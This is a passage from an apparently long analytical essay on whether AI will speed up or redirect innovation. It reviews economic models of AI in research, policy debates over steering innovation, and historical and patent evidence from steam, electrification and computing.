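In the main simulation, ambition nearly doubles and then falls by about 1 per cent, too little to detect in real data. With the alternative values, ambition falls by about three-quarters from its peak, although the growth of knowledge ends only about 6 per cent below its peak. Both sets of values are illustrations rather than estimates, so the model shows only that competition can push research back towards safe projects.

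The reversal disappears if distant discoveries create no more follow-on opportunities than nearby ones, or if researchers interfere with one another so much that new entrants add little. If AI gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, more firms enter, projects become less ambitious and knowledge grows faster, while the opposite happens if AI gets relatively more expensive.

Bazzichi and colleagues also prove that firms choose a shorter distance than is best for society whenever a discovery adds less than about 172 per cent to the stock of knowledge, a condition that practically any real discovery meets. Firms take into account that follow-on research will end their monopoly, but ignore its benefits to everyone else. The proof holds the number of firms and the level of automation fixed, so it covers only part of what a policy would change. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger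 and longer protection for innovators may encourage radical work. But longer monopolies could also delay the follow-on research that makes distant discoveries so valuable.

The evidence is also mixed on the model's assumption that combining distant ideas produces the most radical inventions. In a 2015 study that Bazzichi and colleagues cite, Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili found that patents that opened new topics tended to come from searching among closely related ideas, while broad combinations were associated with economic value. The distance between the ideas combined may therefore be a better guide to an invention's economic value than to its novelty.

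### Filling gaps or moving outwards

The economist Joshua Gans (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about powerful AI, largely because he assumes that it does something different. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* represents questions as points on a line, with similar answers to neighbouring questions. Researchers can fill a gap between two known answers or move past the last one. In this model, AI can work out answers between known ones (interpolate) but not beyond them (extrapolate). For example, if researchers know how a drug works at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100.

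In the model, AI perfectly answers every question in a gap between known answers if the gap is no wider than AI's range, and is no help with wider gaps. Researchers' rewards depend on how much their findings help others make decisions. Without AI, a finding at distance d beyond the last known answer is worth d − d²/6, in suitable units. The subtracted term reflects the uncertainty that remains in the gap between the two. A finding at distance 3 has the highest value, 1.5. If AI can fill the gap, that uncertainty disappears and the finding is worth d.

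Suppose research costs almost nothing, so that researchers simply choose the most valuable distance:

| AI's range | Distance researchers choose | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

When AI's range is 1, it is too weak for researchers to gain by adjusting to it. At a range of 2, they do better by taking a shorter step that AI can fill in behind them, which Gans calls working "to the AI". AI makes them more ambitious than they were without it only when its range exceeds 3. The largest drop comes just above a range of 1.5, where researchers suddenly halve the length of their step. If research is expensive enough, the stage of shorter steps disappears, so Gans does not predict it in every field.

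AI also makes some gaps more attractive to fill. Suppose it can predict results across gaps of up to 25 milligrams. The two tested doses are 40 milligrams apart, which is too far, but one more test at 30 milligrams would leave two gaps of 20, and AI could then predict the result of every dose in between.

Gans regards the shorter steps as an efficient adjustment, because people get reliable answers across the whole interval. But his welfare analysis also finds a range of AI abilities at which researchers already take shorter steps while a planner who valued future discoveries would still prefer the longer one. It also finds that AI raises the value of occasional discoveries much farther away than usual. If AI's range is 10 and someone makes a discovery 18 units away, one follow-up discovery at the midpoint lets AI cover the whole interval.

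These results concern AI used by the people who apply research. A later version of the paper adds AI used by researchers themselves, which Gans finds encourages consolidation by making work in established areas easier. In his companion paper, *Growth in AI Knowledge*, more novel research does not necessarily bring faster growth. When ideas are getting harder to find, AI with a modest range can raise growth by encouraging incremental work that packs known answers closer together. AI with a long range encourages exploration, which leaves knowledge more thinly spread and can slow growth.

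How far this applies depends on whether interpolation is a fair description of AI. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) argues that it is not, because a generative model discovers the structure of its space during training, whereas ordinary interpolation uses a space whose coordinates are given beforehand. In a space with very many dimensions, the regions between training examples are also vast, and nearby examples are a poor guide to what those regions contain.

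The argument is philosophical and does not measure how far AI can reach. It does show a weakness in picturing knowledge as a line, where "between" and "beyond" are easy to tell apart. A link between two distant fields could count as interpolation because it lies between things already known, yet Bazzichi and colleagues call such a link radical.

### If AI refines knowledge and people create

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between AI and people more strictly. AI condenses existing knowledge into a manageable amount of "refined knowledge", which people use to come up with new technology. If the stock of knowledge and the power of AI both double, researchers have the same amount to absorb as before.

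Researchers are most productive with a moderate amount of refined knowledge, because too little gives them few ideas to build on and too much overwhelms them. Faster progress in AI reduces this overload, but AI also discards material that might have proved useful. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and later used to make motorways safer. A specialised AI tool for road builders might have filtered out research on runways.

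In a range just below the peak, this loss outweighs the relief, and faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive. Mi and colleagues call this the "AI trap". In their model, faster AI progress always raises long-run growth, even inside the trap. If AI improves by 1 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent rise in technology adds half a per cent to the stock of knowledge, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If AI improves by 1.5 per cent a year, technology grows by 3 per cent. Inside the trap, the extra growth requires a larger share of workers to be in research.

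The "trap" is a harmful side effect of progress, but it doesn't block progress. The model has only one kind of technology, so any change of direction has to be inferred from how AI tools filter ideas. If they discard ideas from other industries, inventions that borrow from those industries should become rarer.

The discoveries that AI systems made in 2026 also count against the assumption that only people create new knowledge. *NOVA* (2026) models AI that searches for new knowledge itself. A system generates candidate results, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. Each accepted result influences what the system tries next, so it can either keep exploring or get stuck on what it already does well.

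An AI research system may never generate some kinds of result, or may forget ones it has already found. Its verifier may reject valid results or accept false ones. If research relies on such systems, its direction depends heavily on what can be checked. Mathematics would advance faster than other fields, both because computers can check proofs and because it needs no laboratory.

### What becomes profitable to invent

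So far, AI has changed what researchers can do, but its effects on prices and markets may matter as much. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, gives the standard account of how prices and markets guide invention. A price effect draws inventors towards technologies that make expensive goods, and so towards technologies that use scarce resources. A market-size effect draws them towards technologies that many people or machines can use, and so towards technologies that use abundant resources.

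Suppose a firm can invent a tool either for engineers or for labourers. If the number of engineers doubles and the price of what they produce falls by 20 per cent, revenue from their output grows by 60 per cent, so the firm has more reason to invent the engineers' tool. If the price falls by 60 per cent instead, that revenue shrinks by 20 per cent. The more easily buyers can replace other goods with the ones engineers make, the less the price falls and the more reason firms have to invent tools for the workers who have become more abundant.

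Acemoglu used the framework to explain why technology favoured skilled workers in the roughly sixty years before he wrote, but unskilled workers in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The framework also suggests why a large rise in wages, such as continental Europe's in the 1970s, may have shifted invention in favour of capital.

By the same reasoning, uneven acceleration would partly correct itself. If AI makes thinking abundant, the market-size effect favours inventions that use a lot of it. But when abundant thinking cannot replace laboratory space, clinical trials or skilled manual work, those become relatively expensive, and inventing ways to use less of them becomes more profitable. Slow experiments would still hold back drug development at first, but they would also attract money to robotic laboratories and faster trials, which could help the field catch up later.

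### Can governments steer innovation usefully?

If incentives influence the direction of innovation, governments can change that direction by changing the incentives. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have warned that innovation skewed towards replacing workers can hold down wages and productivity growth. New technology can also create tasks at which people have the advantage, so in their view much depends on the balance between replacing workers and creating such tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which summarises this argument, adds that economists seldom examine smaller influences on AI research, such as publication norms, leaderboards and benchmark design. For instance, a test that scores AI working alone gives developers little reason to make AI better at assisting people.

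Much of the case for steering innovation concerns "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without raising productivity enough to create demand for labour elsewhere. Supermarket self-checkout is the usual example, because customers do the cashier's work and the shop saves little.

In *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues against steering. To identify a so-so technology in advance, officials would have to predict how workers will use it, how much it will raise productivity, what it will do to jobs in other firms and what later inventions it will make possible. Even inventors are poor at predicting these things. In 1964 Theodore Maiman, who had built the first laser a few years earlier, described it as "a solution seeking a problem."

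EIG also points to the mechanical telephone switch, which displaced many of the women who worked as operators. These women were less likely to be working years later, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. Later generations of young women found other work without lasting harm, and the switches were a step toward digital telecommunications. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone. It adds that large AI companies, which know far more than their regulators, might shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

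These objections are strong against judging individual products by their likely effect on jobs, but weaker against broader measures. EIG acknowledges that public money helped create the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, and that grants and subsidies shape innovation. It distinguishes such funding from judging products by their effect on jobs because grant reviewers do not have to forecast the demand for labour.

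Uncertainty about the future doesn't show that private firms choose the right direction either. Bazzichi and colleagues and Gans each find specific reasons why firms would be too cautious. To act on those findings precisely, officials would again need knowledge they lack, such as how far AI can reliably interpolate in a given field. Funding more high-risk research across many fields requires much less foresight than deciding which AI products should exist, so it is the easier kind of steering to defend.

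### Which application comes first

In these models, AI changes research directly, but it could also change the society that decides what to research. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the first major applications will affect who has power, what tools people have and how they think about AI, and so will shape what follows.

It describes three possible paths. On the first, AI has modest effects until it suddenly begins to improve itself very fast, and extremely capable systems arrive in a world much like today's. On the second, AI first speeds up the economy and most research, so society gains wealth and experience with autonomous systems but may also face mass unemployment. On the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, for better or worse.

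Forethought doubts that the change will be sudden, because current systems already seem close to causing important changes and technology rarely advances in large jumps. It also thinks people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. If tools for forecasting and coordination would help society handle more powerful AI, funders could try to get those tools developed sooner.

This gives redirection more scope than a model of firms and research tasks can. A government with good forecasting tools might fund quite different technologies from one dealing with mass unemployment. But the paths are illustrations with no probabilities attached, and Forethought doesn't estimate how much money or effort it would take to reverse the order of two developments. The argument also matters less if later events cancel out early differences.

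### How to tell the models apart

Several of these models predict that AI will make research less adventurous under some conditions, so a study that found such a narrowing would not show which model was right. If Gans is right, better AI will eventually reverse the narrowing, but more automation may deepen it if the cause is competition, as in the model of Bazzichi and colleagues.

The models also measure AI's ability differently. Gans measures it by how wide a gap AI can fill, while Bazzichi and colleagues measure it by the share of tasks AI does. A system could do nearly every task in a laboratory and still be unreliable far from existing results. Both mechanisms could operate at once, in which case researchers would be able to go further but would be afraid of losing their reward.

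| Source | What AI is assumed to do | What would support the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Reason and simulate | Fields that need few experiments pull ahead, whatever their markets are like |
| Bazzichi and colleagues | Take over research tasks and link distant ideas | Projects become safer mainly where rivals displace innovators quickly |
| Gans | Answer questions between known results | New results appear at the limit of what AI can fill in, and spread out as it improves |
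| Mi and colleagues | Condense knowledge for people | Inventors borrow less from other industries and each advance takes more researchers |
| *NOVA* | Propose new results itself | Progress follows the quality of verification |

Acemoglu's framework includes no assumption about what AI can do. Researchers can test it by checking whether invention responds to prices and markets, for example whether spending on laboratory automation rises fastest where experiments have become the most expensive step.

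Drug testing would be a good setting for comparing Gans's account with that of Bazzichi and colleagues. Suppose a new model can reliably predict drug effects across wider gaps between tested doses than the old model could. On Gans's account, laboratories that had spaced their tests to suit the old model should space them further apart as soon as they trust the new one, whether or not they have close competitors. On Bazzichi and colleagues' account, the response should depend on how long a successful firm can expect to keep its market. Comparing otherwise similar drugs with long and short periods of protection from competition would help to separate the two explanations.

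Researchers can estimate the distance between ideas from patent citations or from the similarity of the language in scientific papers. The language measure could be misleading, because papers written with the same AI tools may sound more alike even when their ideas are no closer. More direct evidence would come from comparing what laboratories chose to test, such as doses, proteins or materials, before and after a better tool became available.

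## Steam, electricity and computing as case histories

History offers some evidence about how long people take to reorganise their work around a powerful new technology, and whether they then do the same things faster or start doing different ones. Economic models alone are not enough to answer either question. One of the best-studied cases is the electrification of American factories, which took about half a century.

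### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, a factory usually had a single source of power, such as a steam engine or a water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors, through holes that let fire spread. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

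Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, most of them put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. In 1895, a professor visiting a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms.

During the 1890s, some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. For a new mill in Columbia, South Carolina, two equipment makers proposed large motors to turn the line shafts. General Electric proposed seventeen smaller motors, mounted on the ceiling, each driving one group of machines. The owners accepted General Electric's bid, though it was the most expensive. Group drive also gave designers more freedom in laying out factories. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops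 in six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts and a central shaft.

Unit drive went further, with a motor on each machine and no line shafts. A few engineers already favoured it in 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected it to take over for nearly all large tools. But a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926. Nobody collected full figures on which system factories used, so Devine infers from technical journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of electricity companies that unit drive became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

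Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of American factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929.

Productivity took even longer to respond. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that for about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster. Growth picked up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they shared. By then, factories had been using electric motors for about 36 years.

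### Why the gains took so long

A shortage of ideas explains only part of the delay. Unit drive had advocates about a dozen years after the first factory motors, but took roughly another 25 years to become common.

One obstacle was that the old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory spends $80 on labour and materials for each item it makes. A new one would spend $65, plus $25 to pay for the building and machines, or $90 in total. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it is cheaper. If the new design cut running costs to $50, the total would fall to $75 and replacing the factory would save money. A modest improvement therefore spreads mainly as firms build new plants, while a very large one can spread faster. David and Wright think the strong investment climate of the 1920s mattered partly because it led firms to build new, fully electric plants.

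The machines were another obstacle, because toolmakers had designed them to be driven by belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909, 64 per cent of factories' motor capacity ran on power the factories generated themselves. Ten years later, 57 per cent ran on power from electricity companies, which by then had large steam turbines and long-distance transmission. David and Wright note that these companies also had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks.

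These obstacles reinforced one another. Most customers still had shafts, so toolmakers had less reason to design machines around motors, and while few such machines existed, customers gained less from switching to motors. Economists use the term "co-invention" for the inventing that users of a new technology must do themselves. In factories, it included new layouts, work routines and ways of handling materials. Much of this was worth doing only once motors and cheap power were available, so slow adoption delayed further invention as well as the benefits of existing technology.

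### Cheaper power and different factories

Part of electricity's effect was plain acceleration, as factories did the same work with cheaper power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was less than 1 per cent of total cost.

Unit drive used still less energy, but the freedom to place machines in the order of the work mattered much more. In single-storey buildings, materials could move steadily through the plant. Removing the overhead shafts made room for travelling cranes and skylights. Workers could take portable power tools to a large object instead of moving the object to a machine.

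In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising manufacturers' reports at a time when unit drive was still rare, and manufacturers whose projects had failed were less likely to report them. The typical gain may therefore have been smaller, but it would have to be smaller by a factor of twenty or more to fall below the saving on coal.

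Electrification redirected invention as well as accelerating it, because it changed what was worth inventing. Engineers worked on small electric cranes, hand-held power tools and machine tools with their own motors, all of which would have been much less useful in a factory full of drive belts. New continuous processes in the chemical industry relied on electrical controls. Electrical equipment became one of the fastest-growing industries of the early twentieth century, with output rising by about 10 per cent a year.

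It is harder to say how much of this change electricity caused. Cheap alternating-current motors ran at a nearly fixed speed, which suited machines that did one job all day. Factories were moving towards such machines in the same years, and Devine cannot tell whether the motors caused the specialisation or resulted from it. Henry Ford's assembly line, which also raised output, had separate origins, although power delivered by wires suited it better than power delivered by shafts.

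The labour market changed at the same time. Mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, stopped during the First World War, and Congress later restricted it. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently just as unit drive gave them a way to do it. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to both changes, so the surge does not measure the effect of electricity alone.

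### Steam

Steam also took a long time to affect the wider economy. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but according to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the wider gains came only after 1830. The main reason is that productivity gains in a small part of the economy raise overall productivity only slightly. If the industries that use steam make up 5 per cent of the economy and become 20 per cent more productive, the economy as a whole becomes only 1 per cent more productive.

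Steam changed little inside American mills, where its effect was close to pure acceleration. Devine explains that owners who switched from water to steam before 1870 kept the same shafts and belts. They chose steam because it was available where and when water power was not, or because it cost less.

Steam had a larger effect on the course of technology outside the mill. A factory with an engine did not need a river, so manufacturers could build in towns and near coal. A steam engine on wheels was the basis of the railway, which had no equivalent in the age of water power. Someone who studied only cotton mills would have missed these changes and concluded that steam was just a better source of power than the water wheel.

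Electricity depended on the steam technology it was replacing. Between 1899 and 1909, the capacity of the steam engines that generated electricity in American factories grew nearly a hundredfold. Steam turbines later helped make power from the electricity companies cheap. The need for continued improvements in steam power limited how early factories could have electrified.

### Computing and office work

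In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David used the factory story to explain this puzzle in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), arguing that it was too early to expect computers to have raised productivity much.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reported that computers provided less than 1 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 14 per cent by 1990. In the late 1980s, computerisation was therefore roughly as far along as factory electrification had been at the start of the twentieth century.

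Office automation had by then been under way for decades. Early computers were large machines that specialists ran in air-conditioned rooms. In the 1970s, companies bought dedicated word processors for repetitive documents such as contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced these in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible and could run software from many suppliers. But many firms used them largely as terminals for the old central machine, much as earlier manufacturers had used motors to turn their old shafts. In 1999, office workers still spent a great deal of time on orders, invoices and payments.

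Computers did not reliably speed up old tasks. An employee writing a business letter now had to deal with style sheets, file storage and backups, and somebody had to maintain the equipment. Owning a personal computer could cost a company ten times its purchase price. Some of the clearer benefits were new kinds of work and service, such as desktop publishing and worldwide hotel reservations. The improvements in service were largely missing from output statistics.

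Studies of individual companies give more direct evidence of co-invention. Computers at first seemed to earn much higher returns than other equipment, but most of the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for educated staff, training and reorganisation. Companies that bought many computers had also invested heavily in changing how they worked, and early estimates attributed the returns from those changes to the computers. The studies compared firms rather than running experiments, so well-run companies may simply have been more likely to make both investments.

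David also argues that computing could have taken a different course. Designers had begun building systems for particular tasks, such as word processing and factory control, but the versatile personal computer drove many of these systems out of the market. More specialised systems might have raised productivity sooner, though David sees no basis for judging whether society would have been better off. So a general-purpose technology can close off some lines of development while opening others.

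### The case for treating AI like electricity

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that if AI resembles electricity or computing, regulation can develop gradually alongside it, whereas a sharp break could quickly make existing laws and methods of government obsolete.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the comparison between AI and electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects society mainly when people deploy it, and that four steps have to happen first: developers improve what models can do, companies turn those abilities into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limits. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.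 In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of the argument, Narayanan compares organisational change to the electrification of factories and expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, many of them unpredictable, but think these would be gradual even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because a system that redesigns its own software does not thereby remove obstacles in the companies and institutions around it.

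The history of factory electrification supports them on several points. Manufacturers had working motors for decades before most of them reorganised production, and many of the obstacles had nothing to do with the motors' quality. This history also shows why sales or usage figures can mislead. In 1895 the mill in Taftville had adopted electricity but still had the layout of a steam-powered mill.

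The history of electricity gives less support to the idea that change will be continuous. Factories electrified slowly, yet the process ended in what David and Wright call a discontinuity, with productivity growth in manufacturing rising more than fivefold. This surge hardly shows in long-run averages for the whole economy. On one measure that David cites, American productivity grew at about 1.4 per cent a year both before and after 1929. Whether electricity broke the trend therefore depends on whether one measures manufacturing or the whole economy, and over how long a period.

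A slow technology can also change the course of invention. The machine tools of 1929 were different from those of 1890, as well as better. Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have tried to prepare for an industrial world, but could not usefully have tried to predict electricity or computers. Their argument is about the limits of forecasting, so it is compatible with a large change of direction.

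The obstacles may also be weaker for AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI should be compared with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years, rather than with personal computers. Like search engines, AI reaches users through devices and networks they already have, whereas factory owners who adopted electricity early often had to install a generator. But people could start using a search engine without redesigning their workplace, so its rapid spread is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a car factory can reorganise.

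Narayanan and Kapoor also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They think many limits on AI should lie outside the systems themselves. Past delays cannot show that governments and companies will choose to keep such limits, especially if they fear falling behind a competitor.

### If AI replaces most human labour

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of this history. Garfinkel describes AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, and finds that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually, with different effects arriving at different times. But Garfinkel argues that AI could become more than a general-purpose technology. If it ends up replacing human labour in most domains, the closest comparisons would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

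The condition matters because people did the co-invention in all the earlier cases. Engineers redesigned the factories, managers rearranged the work and employees learned new routines. AI that could do most human work could itself plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff, so some of the usual causes of delay would shrink as AI improved. It might also save enough money to justify scrapping old factories and offices, as in the example with running costs of $50.

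Even if AI replaced human labour, other delays would remain, such as the time a town council takes to reach a decision or the time needed to build a power station. The Industrial Revolution is also a poor precedent for a sudden break. The gains from steam took about sixty years to appear, so the change was gradual for the people living through it, even though its eventual extent was revolutionary. Garfinkel's argument is therefore stronger on how far AI could change society than on how fast.

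*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* goes further and doubts that even the Industrial Revolution is a large enough comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work. If machines take over that too, it is unclear what work is left for people. For workers, this is a serious difference from every earlier case. Its effect on the path of technology matters most in research.

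### A technology that does research

Many people who reject the analogy between AI and past technologies do so because AI can carry out research, including research on AI, whereas a steam engine could not design a better steam engine. Microscopes and computers had already taken over parts of research, but by 2026 AI systems were also proposing ideas in mathematics, testing some of them and deciding what to try next.

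If manufacturers in 1883 had had AI researchers who thought of unit drive at once, they would have saved about twelve years. The researchers could also have designed suitable machine tools and better turbines much sooner. But workers would still have had to build the power stations and lay the cables, and owners would still have had factories that were too good to scrap. My guess is that AI research might have shortened the wait of about four decades by one or two. How much time it saves depends on how much of a delay comes from not knowing what to do.

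The comparison with factories may be too pessimistic about invention itself. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb observe that economic models are of little use in predicting when the next big idea will come, but can help explain when firms adopt one. The histories of steam, electricity and computing are also mostly about adoption. If laboratories reorganise quickly around AI, the number of inventions could rise steeply while most businesses are still working out how to use the previous ones. Reorganising would be easier in mathematics, which has no machinery to replace, than in fields that depend on experiments.

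### Three cases, all of them successful

Three slow cases are weak evidence for a general rule. If half of all general-purpose technologies spread quickly, three chosen at random would all be slow one time in eight. These three are also linked, since steam engines generated much of the electricity and computers run on it. It is also unclear which technologies count as general-purpose. David and Wright discuss a list that includes the water wheel, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system, and they worry that the concept is getting out of hand.

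Historians also chose steam, electricity and computing because they succeeded. In the 1950s, someone using the first two as a guide could have predicted that nuclear power would transform industry after a few decades of delay. Enthusiasts were promising electricity too cheap to meter, and it never came. A long wait can end in either success or failure. David and Wright think the history of electricity showed that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow.

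Similar numbers can make the cases look more alike than they are. By one measure, computers spread faster than electric power, going from about half a per cent to 38 per cent of the relevant total in 18 years, compared with 25 for electric power (the last few years for computers are an extrapolation). David prefers, with good reason, to compare computers with the motors that drove individual tools and machines, since those motors did more for productivity. By that measure, both technologies' shares grew by about 26 per cent a year, but David and Wright warn that the close match may be a coincidence.

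A technology can spread faster in one country but raise productivity more in another. In Britain, productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. As in America, output grew faster than capital across a wide range of industries. Once British factories began to electrify, they did so faster than American ones and had caught up by the end of the 1930s, but their productivity rose much less. David and Wright suggest this was because American managers had more experience of high wages and American high schools supplied more workers who could adapt to changing routines.

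Japan adopted steam before electricity, as America did, but its age of steam was much shorter, and from the mid-1920s its factories electrified at about the American pace. The two histories are not independent, because Japan could adopt machines and methods that American firms had already developed. Japan's experience shows how quickly a follower can catch up, but not what engineers would have invented if electricity had arrived fifty years earlier, or if nobody had made steam work first.

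## What patents and growth statistics show about past technologies

Patent records cover millions of inventions, most of which had little impact. They therefore give a broader view of what inventors worked on, and how that changed, than histories of technology's great successes do.

The simplest approach is to count patents by field. Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, found that electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1 per cent of American patents in 1850 to almost 10 per cent in 1930. ("GPT" here stands for "general-purpose technology".) Mechanical inventions fell from 40 to 36 per cent over the same period. This change in the mix of inventions is the plainest form of redirection. Mechanical engineers did not necessarily become less inventive, because the total number of patents grew about fiftyfold.

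### How citations measure influence

Patent counts show where inventors worked, but not whether an invention helped people in other fields. Researchers use citations to study that. An American patent has to list the earlier patents it builds on, and an examiner decides what goes on the final list. An invention was probably important if many later patents cite it, and probably original if its own patent cites few earlier ones.

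Economists measure how widely an invention's influence has spread with a "generality" score:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is the share of the citations that come from one field. Suppose ten later patents cite a new valve: six for pumps, two for engines and two for surgical instruments. The squared shares are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.44, so the valve's generality is 1 − 0.44, or 0.56. If all ten were for pumps, its generality would be 0.

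The raw score is too low for patents with few citations. A patent with two citations, for example, can never score above 0.5, because the citations can come from at most two fields. Multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, corrects for this and raises the valve's score to 0.62. A problem that is harder to fix is that the formula treats all fields as equally far apart. Ten citations spread evenly over five neighbouring branches of chemistry give a raw score of 0.8, while ten split evenly between surgery and aircraft give only 0.5.

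### Computing passes the test and electricity fails it

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, looked for general-purpose technologies among about three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They concentrated on the 780 most cited, which averaged about 205 citations each. No single measure identified general-purpose technologies convincingly. Chemical patents tended to have the highest generality scores, partly because the Patent Office divides chemistry into many closely related classes. Patents whose citations arrived unusually late were mostly in old, slow-moving fields such as packaging.

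Hall and Trajtenberg therefore selected patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 for their own generality, for the generality of the patents that cited them, and for the growth of patenting in their class over the next five years. Twenty patents qualified, and 18 of them concerned information and communication technology. Seven covered software built from reusable "objects" or displayed in windows, and four covered commerce and communication over the internet. The two exceptions were a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

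The result partly reflects the growth requirement, which favoured computing classes because they were already among the fastest-growing. Some of that growth came from semiconductor companies building up stocks of patents to protect themselves in lawsuits and bargain with rivals, so more patents did not always mean more invention.

In the same year, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to electricity in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004) and concluded that it did not qualify. They sorted American patents from the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and traced their citations between 1976 and 2002. The electrical patents had been more original when they were new, but they were later cited less often than other patents, from a narrower range of fields and over a shorter period. Only two of the ten most general patents were electrical.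 Moser and Nicholas suggested that the productivity surge of the 1920s came from the scientific advances of the late nineteenth century as a whole, not from electricity alone.

### What citations miss

Electricity failed a patent-citation test for general-purpose technologies, which casts doubt on the test. Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that inventors stop citing a technology once it becomes common knowledge. Someone who patents an electric drill today has no reason to cite the first electric motors. Adapting Solow's remark about computers, they write: "We find electricity everywhere but in the patent statistics". The problem was worse in Moser and Nicholas's test because they counted citations from about fifty years after the patents, when electricity was already commonplace.

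Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey add in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that manufacturers never patented much of what electricity made possible, such as new factory layouts. The sample also left out computing and communications for lack of data, although both depend entirely on electricity. How patents are classified matters too. One of the most general patents was for an electrical contact, but Moser and Nicholas attributed its generality to the chemistry of its silver-copper alloy.

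Kander and colleagues also ran a test that does not involve patents, comparing electricity use with energy productivity, the value an industry produces per unit of energy, in four parts of the Swedish economy between 1915 and 1987. In machinery and chemicals, which used electricity for many purposes, the two moved together over the long run, and energy productivity adjusted to electricity use rather than the other way round. They found no such relationship in metals, which used electricity mainly for heating, or in railways, which used it mainly to move trains.

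Part of a gain like this can be an artifact of how energy is counted. A power station might burn three units of coal to make one unit of electricity. A factory that switches from three units of coal to one unit of this electricity then appears three times as energy-efficient, though the country burns as much coal as before. Kander and colleagues recalculated their figures as if each industry had burned the fuel for its own electricity, and the relationship remained. Enflo, Kander and Schön (2009), in *Electrification and energy productivity*, reached the same conclusion for 1930 to 1990.

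The Swedish evidence fits the history of factories that reorganised around electric motors, but some other cause, such as better-trained engineers, could have raised both electricity use and energy productivity. The evidence is also about how well industries used energy, so it is little help in judging what people invented.

Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, returned to patents but searched their text instead of relying on citations. A text search can find connections to electricity that citations miss. For example, Ampex's 1960 patent for a tape recorder cites only mechanical, computing and communications patents, but its description is full of electrical terms. According to the paper's 2017 draft, the share of non-electrical patent classes that used electrical vocabulary rose from less than 5 per cent in 1850 to more than 80 per cent by the end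 of the 1930s.

Petralia also counted how often patents combined inventions from different fields. The tape recorder, for example, needed both a better way of recording signals and more precise electrical control of the machine's speed, so its patent made claims in both areas. By the early 1920s, electrical technologies appeared in patents alongside a wider range of other patent classes than mechanical or chemical technologies did. This wider range and the rapid growth in electrical patents are enough to qualify electricity as a general-purpose technology after all.

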